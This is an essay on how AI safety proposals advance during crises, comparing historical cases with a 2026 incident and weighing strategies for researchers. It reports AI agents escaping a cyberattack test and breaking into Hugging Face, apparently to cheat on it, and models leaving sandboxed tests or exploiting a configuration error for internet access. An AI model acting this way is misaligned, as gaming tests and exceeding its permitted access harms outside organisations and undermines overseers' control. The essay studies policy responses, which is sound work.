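Forty-one senators or one reluctant governor can normally stop an AI safety law, but in a crisis the same officials may pass within weeks a proposal they have ignored for years. Many people who work on AI policy therefore expect their ideas to be seriously considered only after an accident. After an accident in July 2026, several old ideas suddenly advanced, some much further than others.

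### Ideas that are lying around

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this view in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, though people often date it to 1962, when the book first appeared. Friedman thought governments were so attached to existing arrangements that only a crisis, actual or perceived, could produce real change. When one came, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thought people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians had to act.

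Milton Friedman's argument for floating exchange rates is an example of an idea taken up in a crisis. He made it in a 1953 essay, and the main Western governments let their rates float twenty years later, when the post-war system of fixed rates broke down. By then they may have had no choice, whether or not he had written the essay.

Friedman's claim that only crises produce change is probably too strong. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an online essay about lobbying in Washington, mostly accepts it, but a commenter objected that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without a crisis. The economist Bryan Caplan takes nearly the opposite view, arguing in a passage quoted in *Having “ideas that are lying around”* that the public is most open to reason when it is calm and things are going well. Both men could be right if crises make governments more likely to act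 but less likely to choose well. Friedman never said that the best available idea would win, so even if he was right, money or prestige could still decide which ideas are available and which of them officials take up.

The political scientist John Kingdon thought a major policy change takes more than a crisis and an idea. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately: officials come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes, for instance after an election. A major change becomes likely when all three come together, which happens only in short policy windows. Somebody also has to connect them, and Kingdon noticed that such people often have a solution first and then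 wait for a problem to attach it to.

When good proposals are ready in a crisis but the people in power don't want them, Friedman's account suggests that they will use one anyway, while Kingdon's suggests that they may do nothing.

We can't tell which of them is right by looking only at successes. Suppose 200 proposals are available when a crisis comes, and Congress passes four of them. Each of the four laws will have an impressive history of early advocates, but a proposal's chance of success was only 2%. A fair test has to include the ideas that were ready but weren't adopted.

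### Who pays before the crisis

Storing a document costs nothing, but somebody has to keep it up to date and know whom to call in a crisis. Suppose two researchers do this for $400,000 a year, and the chance of a relevant crisis is 10% each year. The chance of a crisis within three years is 27%, so donors who want quick results will stop paying too early. A ten-year commitment costs $4 million and raises the chance to only 65%.

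Friedman had a secure university post, and his book grew out of lectures he gave in 1956 at a conference sponsored by the Volker Fund, a foundation whose money came from a furnishings business. Large companies also have the money to wait for a crisis. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an online essay on how AI safety advocates could prepare for one, puts the number of registered federal AI lobbyists at more than 3,500.

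Taxpayers can also fund policy work before a crisis. Congress set up a commission on cybersecurity, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a major break-in at American government agencies and companies. According to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the government carried out about 80% of the recommendations over five years, and they shaped a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The commission included sitting members of Congress, so its ideas already had supporters who could vote for them.

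Money may therefore matter most before a crisis, when few people are paying attention. If a donor funds one proposal for ten years and lets another lapse, officials will have fewer options to choose from later, even if they choose purely on merit.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In April 2008, US Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a memo on what to do if the banking system started to collapse. Their main proposal was to buy up to $500 billion of bad mortgage assets from banks. They also listed alternatives, such as buying shares in the banks.

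The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy bad assets. The House rejected a longer version, share prices plunged, and Congress passed an amended one on 3 October. (*The Pre-Positioning Problem* describes the three-page bill as months old, which confuses it with the April memo, but its main idea really was that old.)

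So far this is what Friedman would expect. But the Treasury then largely abandoned the idea that had got the law through Congress. On 14 October it announced that it would buy $250 billion of shares in banks, six days after Britain announced a similar plan. Many economists had argued during the debate that buying shares would do more good for the money, and the law was vague enough to allow share purchases.

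Congress voted for the prepared idea, but a better one replaced it within two weeks, which is some evidence that quality matters even in a panic. The better idea was also in the memo, which helped. The memo came from people who were neither rich nor famous, but they worked for the one person who could send Congress a rescue bill and expect it to act within days. Banks had good reason to welcome both ideas, so the episode can't show what happens when a prepared idea would hurt a powerful industry.

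### Securing Soviet weapons in 1991

After a failed coup in August 1991, the Soviet Union was falling apart with some 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, proposed using $1 billion of the defence budget to help. They withdrew the plan in mid-November because other members of Congress feared voters would punish them for sending aid abroad.

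The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, had for years funded research on nuclear security and seminars where members of Congress met specialists. It also supported a Harvard study, led by Ashton Carter, of what could happen to the weapons if the Soviet state broke up. On 19 November the foundation's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and others to meet Nunn and a senior Republican senator, Richard Lugar. Two days later Carter briefed more senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan that provided up to $400 million to secure and destroy weapons. The resulting programme later helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up all the nuclear weapons on their soil.

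The crisis and the main sponsor were the same in both attempts, but the broad plan failed and the narrow one passed about twelve days later. The content of the proposal seems to have mattered, as Kingdon would expect. Lugar's support and Carter's briefing were also new in the second attempt, and may partly explain why it passed.

The foundation spent very little compared with the defence budget, but its money had paid for the research and helped researchers and senators get to know each other over several years. Harvard's name probably helped too. The plan was also easier to accept than AI safety rules usually are, because it took well under 1% of the defence budget and no American industry stood to lose from it.

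### The pandemic plans

Governments had prepared for a pandemic far more thoroughly than for either of those crises. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second. The White House had a 69-page playbook from 2016. In 2019 American officials rehearsed the response to a fictional flu pandemic that began in China, and the exercise revealed confusion about who would be in charge.

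When COVID-19 arrived, the Trump administration didn't follow the playbook, which its officials considered out of date. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy was for influenza and included little about how to stop a virus from spreading. The official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had virtually abandoned the strategy when it first encountered the pandemic.

Governments instead took ideas from outside pandemic planning. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* counts the huge income support programmes of 2020 as a success for Friedman's theory. Sending people cheques was an old idea, but it came from economists, not pandemic planners. Vaccine makers used messenger RNA, a technique that public and private money had supported for years. Companies could start using it at once, whereas a pandemic plan needed dozens of agencies to recognise when to act and then carry out their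 parts.

The unused plans show that a proposal can be funded, well written and produced by respected experts, yet still not be adopted when a crisis comes. Some didn't fit the virus, and others had nobody in power who was responsible for them and wanted to use them. American cities likewise dropped new letters to residents, even successful ones, when sending them wasn't already someone's job.

### The Hugging Face breach

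In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has also disclosed that its models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

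The damage was small beside a banking collapse or a pandemic. But safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems might do harmful things that nobody had asked for, and now two leading companies had admitted it. The proposals that followed nearly all had a history:

| Proposal | Earlier origin | Backers' money and position | Who adopted it | Does it bind? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
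| Training pauses | 2023 open letter; Anthropic's 2023 pledge, dropped in February 2026 | A well-funded nonprofit, famous scientists, one frontier company | OpenAI, for its own models | No | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Calls for deeper access; METR's exercise in early 2026 | Small evaluators with good reputations, then two chief executives | Anthropic and OpenAI | Only through contracts | First evaluators chosen |
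| Safety cases | Other hazardous industries; AI researchers from 2024 | Public and philanthropic money; a government institute | OpenAI, for training and internal use | No | In progress |
| External auditors | Company accounting; California's vetoed 2024 bill | State legislators and audit advocates, then the president | Six companies, through the White House accord | No | Companies due to hire them by 31 December |
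| US-China incident channel | Cold War hotline; US-China AI talks in 2024 | The two governments | The two governments | Political promise only | Agreed in September; talks planned for Shenzhen |
| Mandatory federal regulation | State laws; proposals from June 2026 | Anthropic's money, legislators and campaigners, against the president and rival industry money | No one yet | It would | Three main bills, none passed |

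### Pauses and evaluators

The 2023 letter had called for an industry-wide halt, but OpenAI slowed only its own work, while it repaired its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the breach and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. The September incident led to another pause, of 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI would probably have needed to stop and repair its systems even without any open letter.

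Embedded evaluators are a better example of an idea that was ready. These are outsiders who work inside a company and watch how it trains and uses its models. Earlier evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, one of the main evaluators, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Others had already argued for deeper access in general, and METR had tried it in February and March. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told METR how they monitored the models. The companies could approve which private information METR disclosed.

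Companies took up the stronger form of the idea only after the breach. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", after some researchers had left the company with warnings about AI. He promised to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. METR had better evidence than either of them that the idea could work, but it couldn't make a company grant that access.

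Money may have influenced who was brought in first. Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it, and is paying for the work. Over five years, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put $1 billion or more into AI safety. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By contrast, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

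This is the closest example in the episode of a richer backer winning out over a better idea, but nobody has shown that Accenture will do worse work. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. OpenAI chose four specialist groups, including METR and Apollo Research, so wealth wasn't a requirement there.

The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November were weaker than its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but judged that they fell short of employee-level access. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

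Relations were already tense. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

### Safety cases, auditors and a hotline

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, so doubt counts against the developer. Britain began requiring something similar at hazardous plants on land in 1984. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms too, and regulations followed in 1992. The idea already existed, the disaster created the political will to extend it offshore,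 and a regulator could enforce it.

By 2024, AI researchers and Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) were adapting safety cases to AI. OpenAI now says that its embedded assessors will complement its own safety cases. But safety cases had force in the offshore industry because a regulator had to accept them, and no regulator has to accept an AI developer's safety case before training continues.

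External audits also went from a proposed legal requirement to a voluntary commitment. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal means of enforcement.

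CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies in the accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. They will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

The agreement with China was the easiest to reach. It costs companies almost nothing, and the two presidents were already meeting about trade. The idea of a direct line for emergencies was also familiar, since Washington and Moscow had set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to regular talks, which they gave different names, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported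 that the talks would take place by November. Before leaving for China that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that the talks in Shenzhen would establish the channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

### The law that hasn't passed

At least as much preparation had gone into mandatory regulation as into the voluntary measures. In June, before the breach, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful models undergo compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal would let the government block a model that failed. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for this proposal and another on job losses. Trahan and Obernolte's draft law, released the same month, would have overridden state AI rules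 for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured tests. But the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to the incident that gave it publicity. This is an example of what Kingdon meant by solutions becoming attached to problems.

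In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would place a legal duty of care on companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. This was a large change from June, although Trahan's revised bill no longer had Obernolte's formal support. The bill that Hashim and colleagues consider strongest would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast models improve, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

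The ideas in the bills became stronger after the breach and the midterms, but Congress hadn't agreed on any of them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on the core of a law, or even on whether it should override state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

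### Who had to agree

The number of people who had to agree predicts what happened better than the backers' wealth does:

| Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its slowdown | 28 | OpenAI |
| Altman promises embedded evaluators | 53 | OpenAI |
| US-China channel | 66 | Two governments |
| White House accord | 70 | The president and six companies |
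| Federal law | None after 136 | The House, normally 60 senators, and the president |

Kingdon's account fits this better than Friedman's. The breach made the problem obvious and there were plenty of proposals, but the political will existed only in some places. Proposals moved quickly where a willing chief executive or president could act alone, and stalled where an unwilling president could block them. Friedman's account explains why the measures looked familiar, but not why some were adopted and others weren't, because the proposals that failed to become law were already available too.

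A rival to the capital view is that measures were adopted when few people had to agree to them. The two explanations are hard to separate because the measures that needed few signatures also cost the companies little, or came to cost little once the companies had written the terms. Two cases help a little to tell them apart. Anthropic was willing to accept compulsory testing and to spend money promoting it, but no federal law followed, so the company's interests can't have been the obstacle. OpenAI could have given evaluators the promised access without asking anyone, but it gave them less. The company's interest in controlling what outsiders see and publish can explain that, while politics can't.

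Prestige probably helped METR and Apollo Research get chosen, since companies wanted evaluators whose approval the public would believe. It did less for the scientists who wanted a long pause. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, with a budget of at least $1 million, to halt all frontier development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence. These proposals have money, famous supporters or a senator's backing, but no company or legislature has adopted them.

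The breach also came during an election campaign in which AI was a major issue, and just as a much more capable model was due. Either of those alone might have led to some of the same measures. Anthropic's proposal and the Trahan-Obernolte draft were public before July, so their supporters would have kept pushing without a breach. To find out how much readiness matters, researchers would have to compare, across many crises, proposals finished beforehand with equally good ones that weren't. The failures may also be temporary, since the law on reporting cyberattacks came about fifteen months after SolarWinds, and the AI bills have had less than five months.

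## How researchers can get their work heeded in a crisis

Researchers can prepare for the next AI crisis even though they can't control when it comes or who will be in office. People in AI safety have proposed four main strategies: raising money and gaining positions, preparing detailed plans, moving effort from research to advocacy, and winning much broader public support. Few organisations have the resources for all four, and several of the people who recommend a strategy already work on it for a living.

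### What raises the chance of success

To compare the strategies using invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI crisis in the next few years, a 20% chance that a particular idea would fit it, and a 10% chance that the decision-maker knows about the idea. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If advocates raise the last figure to 50% without improving the idea, the result rises to 5%.

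| | Idea fits the crisis | Decision-maker knows it | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| More advocacy | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Better research | 60% | 10% | 3% |
| Both | 60% | 50% | 15% |

Advocacy does better here because hardly anyone knew about the idea. Research can add more when an idea is already famous. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the decision-maker knows about a proposal, but only a 5% chance that it fits the crisis, and its overall chance is 2%. Making sure the decision-maker knows about it would raise the overall chance to only 2.5%, while research that raised the chance of a fit to 20% would raise the overall chance to 8%.

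The calculation also assumes that every idea is worth adopting. If a safeguard is as likely to do harm as an equal amount of good, getting it adopted more often achieves nothing on average. Only research can show whether it is more likely to do good or harm.

Decision-makers also have to be willing to act on an idea. If only one in five of those who knew about a suitable idea were willing, the 5% would fall back to 1%. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress had plenty of proposals in front of them and passed none, so willingness may have been what they lacked most.

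### Gather money and positions first

The most direct way to get a willing decision-maker is to become one, or to help a sympathetic person get the job. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insider approach with results such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But one election can undo such gains, even for someone who spent ten years reaching their position. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was also preparing to weaken and delay parts of its Act.

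Richard Ngo, who was then working at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that this strategy also provokes resistance. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, and prefers to hire and fund those who share its concerns. Because outsiders can't check its motives, and selfish people claim good motives too, Ngo thought it reasonable to judge a policy partly by who would gain power from it.

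He listed some of the resistance he had seen, including hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire donors, and a movement that wants to speed up AI and keep it open to everyone. He also expected strategies that depend on gaining power to become harder, because the growing struggle for control over AI will attract more people who are extremely good at winning such struggles.

Several groups distrust effective altruists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official as saying that Silicon Valley sees them as nearly as far left as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". It is hard to know how much of the opposition is a reaction to the safety movement's pursuit of power. The investors behind Leading the Future, for example, would probably have opposed expensive safety rules even if the people proposing them had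 no money.

Ngo conceded that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power. A commenter went further and suggested that the community should become at least somewhat better at power struggles, even though this would be uncooperative. Ngo preferred work that informs the public or keeps power from becoming concentrated. He also warned against believing that it is your job to guarantee a good outcome, because other people can always spoil such a plan, so you end up trying to control them.

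How much funding and influence a researcher should seek probably depends on what the idea needs. An evaluator needs access to models and enough money to refuse payment from the companies it assesses. That is a good reason to raise money, but the work doesn't require the evaluator's friends to hold a large share of the AI jobs in Washington.

### Prepare in detail

A memo written for an event in early 2026 told people in AI policy to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in the world, as COVID-19 did. Its author had asked people who expected drastic changes within two or three years what they would do when that moment came. Most said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew there.

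The memo recommends that every AI organisation write a checklist instead. The organisation should pick the one to three crises that seem most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, list specific tasks for each that staff can start immediately, and update the list twice a year. Staff should also work backwards from the list to identify what they will wish they had already done. Often this will be finishing a policy draft, or getting to know a legislator's staff and even the people who work for those staff.

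The author had not yet finished such a plan at work, and warned that starting too early could backfire. If an organisation announces a crisis when there isn't one, officials will be less likely to listen to it, or to other organisations, next time. But the author expected most people to start too late because they fear this.

Readers' replies to the memo showed how hard it is to recognise the moment. One thought it had arrived because OpenAI had stopped training. Another thought it wasn't even close, and compared a real crisis moment to the 1929 crash or the attack on Pearl Harbor. An organisation could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which events would prompt it to act, such as a congressional committee calling an emergency hearing.

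When the author posted the memo online after the Hugging Face breach, they wrote at the top that some people had found planning based on it very helpful in their response. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the author is reporting what unnamed people said, and nobody compared those people with similar groups that had no checklist.

The stronger argument for planning ahead is that crises leave no time for it. The September 2026 essay *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* points out that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate, while the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days and about fifteen people made the main decisions. It predicts that a president's first serious attempt to deal with superintelligence will resemble the missile crisis. To check whether China was keeping a deal, the president would have to use the satellites, inspectors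 and export records that already existed. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd note that events often set a government's priorities. George W. Bush, for example, had planned to reduce America's foreign commitments before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Having a plan ready makes it more likely to be carried out, whether or not it is a good one. The memo's author observes that after the same attacks, officials turned earlier reports on intelligence reform into law, but also went to war with Iraq, an enemy they had picked for historical reasons.

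Chinese officials have made some preparations for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a group of AI experts that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao called on governments in September 2024 to prepare for such emergencies. Three months later, a Chinese standards committee released a draft guide on responding to security emergencies in generative AI services. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The experts may have influenced these documents, but such documents often take many months to write, so officials may have started on them before the experts' call.

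AI companies are preparing too. Their leaders are privately working through what would happen after a disaster, most likely a large cyberattack, and plan to brief Congress before angry legislators write new rules, according to an October 2026 Axios report summarised in Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it doesn't treat them as inevitable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. A nonprofit that brings a checklist to a senator's office may therefore find that a company with far more staff has already been there, though arriving without a checklist would be worse.

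Crisis plans can also give officials too much power. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many American states define a disaster so broadly that a governor could use an AI scare to suspend regulations or seize private property. Cato, a libertarian think tank, usually opposes such powers, but its advice would also suit people who want strict AI rules. Governments should decide beforehand what evidence justifies an emergency, which powers it allows and when they end. During the pandemic, several states set limits only after governors had used their powers, and by then the question had become partisan.

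### Move effort from research to advocacy

A finished plan is useless if nobody shows it to an official. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many people worked on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

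Green-Lowe thought this was backwards. He argued that a surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if only two people can build houses, neither should spend the year surveying. Similarly, research that makes advocates more effective does little good when there are hardly any advocates.

He had an obvious stake in the conclusion because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group, and he expected its staff to lose their jobs. So he left the group's ten people out of the count. Including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1 if all ten were advocates. He didn't publish the list of names, so others could repeat the count but can't easily check how he classified people.

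A larger problem is that the count leaves out company staff and government officials, who also use the research. The argument therefore rests on advocates being almost its only users. A researcher whose evaluation METR or OpenAI adopts directly may not need an advocate.

Green-Lowe's list of "orphaned" policies is more persuasive than his ratio. The list has eleven ideas that researchers had proposed but, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail to be adopted. In 2020, for example, researchers proposed that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity. Five years later, he knew of no one who had drafted the clause a company would need to add to its charter. Others had recommended that AI developers carry insurance, but hadn't settled how much.

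One of the eleven was an international hotline for AI incidents. Green-Lowe knew of no plan that specified who would answer it or what the United States should do if China didn't pick up. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel anyway. Detailed drafting may matter less when two presidents want something, but someone will still have to answer those questions before the channel is much use.

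In *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues that good safety practices already exist, but that companies don't apply them and governments don't enforce them. He thinks the outcome depends on between 100 and 1,000 influential people, most of whom have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. CeSIA exists to have those conversations, so he tells readers to discount his view.

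Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence. A reader who looked more generally for concerns about loss of control found them in about 7%. Both figures are low, but the reason is unclear. The organisations may never have heard the argument, or they may have heard it and disagreed, in which case more meetings would help much less.

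Segerie concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from different people. He cites an American study in which a ten-minute conversation on the doorstep moved people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. Repeating the message may be less work than it sounds. Four meetings with each of 1,000 people would come to 4,000 meetings, or about 72 for each of the American advocates in Green-Lowe's count. If the advocates couldn't manage that in a year, it would probably be because important people refused to see them, and hiring more advocates wouldn't fully solve that.

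Experiments with officials give this strategy some support. Brazilian mayors acted on a policy they had only just heard about, while American cities often ignored evidence that their own letters worked. But those policies were simple and ready to use, unlike many ideas for controlling very capable AI.

The best argument for continuing research is that political will can arrive before anyone knows what to do with it. In a forum debate about the 2023 open letter, one participant argued that ChatGPT and its successors had brought AI safety a great deal of public attention without effort from the field, and that the field had only a badly flawed six-month pause to offer. Segerie's own presentations to officials also depend on research. He shows them an experiment in which AI models behaved harmfully to reach their goals, because he has found nothing better for convincing them that the danger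 is real.

Timing can help decide which research to keep. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring frontier AI and verifying that developers keep agreements. After a crisis, their number might grow a hundredfold or more. Work that a government could use within days, such as inspection procedures and records of where AI chips are, should come first. Elaborate cryptographic proofs of how a company trained its model can wait until there is more money, and a government wouldn't trust them on the first day. Choosing research by when it would be needed seems better than setting a fixed ratio of researchers to advocates, although it would discourage the kind of slow, speculative work that produced many of today's ideas.

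### Widen the base of support

A few well-informed officials can't pass a law if most of their colleagues don't care. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups of voters. He thinks people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, worries mainly about extinction but says campaigners have to "take side roads" to bring people to that concern.

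Protests about extinction alone have stayed small. In March 2026, a march on the San Francisco offices of AI companies drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city where much larger marches are common. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

General support for regulation is much higher. *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*, an article on the left-wing news site Common Dreams, reports a June survey in which 63% of Americans said they would rather ban AI than leave it unregulated. The question offered two extremes, and the organisation behind the survey campaigns for regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of which rules people want.

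That uncertainty comes with a broad coalition. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop the risk of extinction from its demands and use up the experts' credibility on weaker policies. For example, a ban on new data centres might please several groups in the coalition, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

Even a coalition made up entirely of specialists can produce a vague message. About ten organisations, most of which had called for international limits on dangerous AI, once wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. Segerie's think tank spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then sent its own version. The drafters may have been right about their readers, but an official who liked the submission still wouldn't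 have known from it what to prevent.

A single demand can keep a coalition together, but that doesn't help much if the people who must act aren't part of it. Segerie's model for such a coalition is the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, in which hundreds of organisations asked for a ban and won a Nobel Peace Prize. More than 90 countries have signed the resulting treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has.

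Broad movements also can't control everyone who speaks or acts in their name. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted on the public forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. Transformer replies that decades of climate activism haven't led to comparable violence against oil executives, and that political organising may give angry people something better to do. Both points are plausible, but a cautious researcher still can't predict from them how an official will react to a proposal associated with such language.

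A broad base answers part of Ngo's objection, because a movement with many kinds of members looks less like a small group trying to take control. But Ngo has also warned that popular movements can do great harm by achieving the wrong goals. He blames environmentalists for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. Specialists could reduce that danger by staying responsible for the text of a proposal while others campaign for it. This works only if the campaigners agree to it before a crisis, since nobody will have time to negotiate during one.

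### Preparing one evaluation method

Suppose a nonprofit with four researchers has developed a working test of whether an AI agent will leave its permitted network when that would help it finish a task. The team has published a paper on the test, but would need to do four more things to prepare the test for a crisis.

The team first needs a draft that someone could adopt with few changes. It should specify which models need the test, when they need it, who runs it and what happens if a model fails. The test should come before a company uses a model internally, because the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The team could write one version for a company's safety framework, one for a contract with outside evaluators and one for a law.

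Drafting a law often reveals problems that a paper can leave vague, and it is much better to find them before a crisis than during an emergency hearing. When Green-Lowe's group wrote a model AI law, congressional offices kept asking which department would enforce it. The group approached NIST, the federal standards agency, and learned that it didn't regulate companies and didn't want to start, so they proposed a new office in the Commerce Department.

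Next, the team needs a list of perhaps a dozen individuals to contact, such as the person who maintains each company's safety framework and the staff who draft bills for the relevant committees. *Our current big stupid* passes on advice from volunteers who are good at this, which is to keep in touch, keep sending useful information, and suggest specific actions, such as a question to ask in a debate. People change jobs often, so someone needs to keep the list up to date.

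Researchers may need someone outside their team to present their work. Experiments on peer review show that a well-known name can strongly affect how reviewers judge the same work, and an official in a crisis has even less time than a reviewer. A retired general might persuade a senator who would ignore a young researcher, while a company's engineers might listen only to another engineer. The presenter must understand the test well enough to admit what it can't detect. If the presenter exaggerates and a model that passed later causes an accident, officials may stop trusting the test and the researchers behind it.

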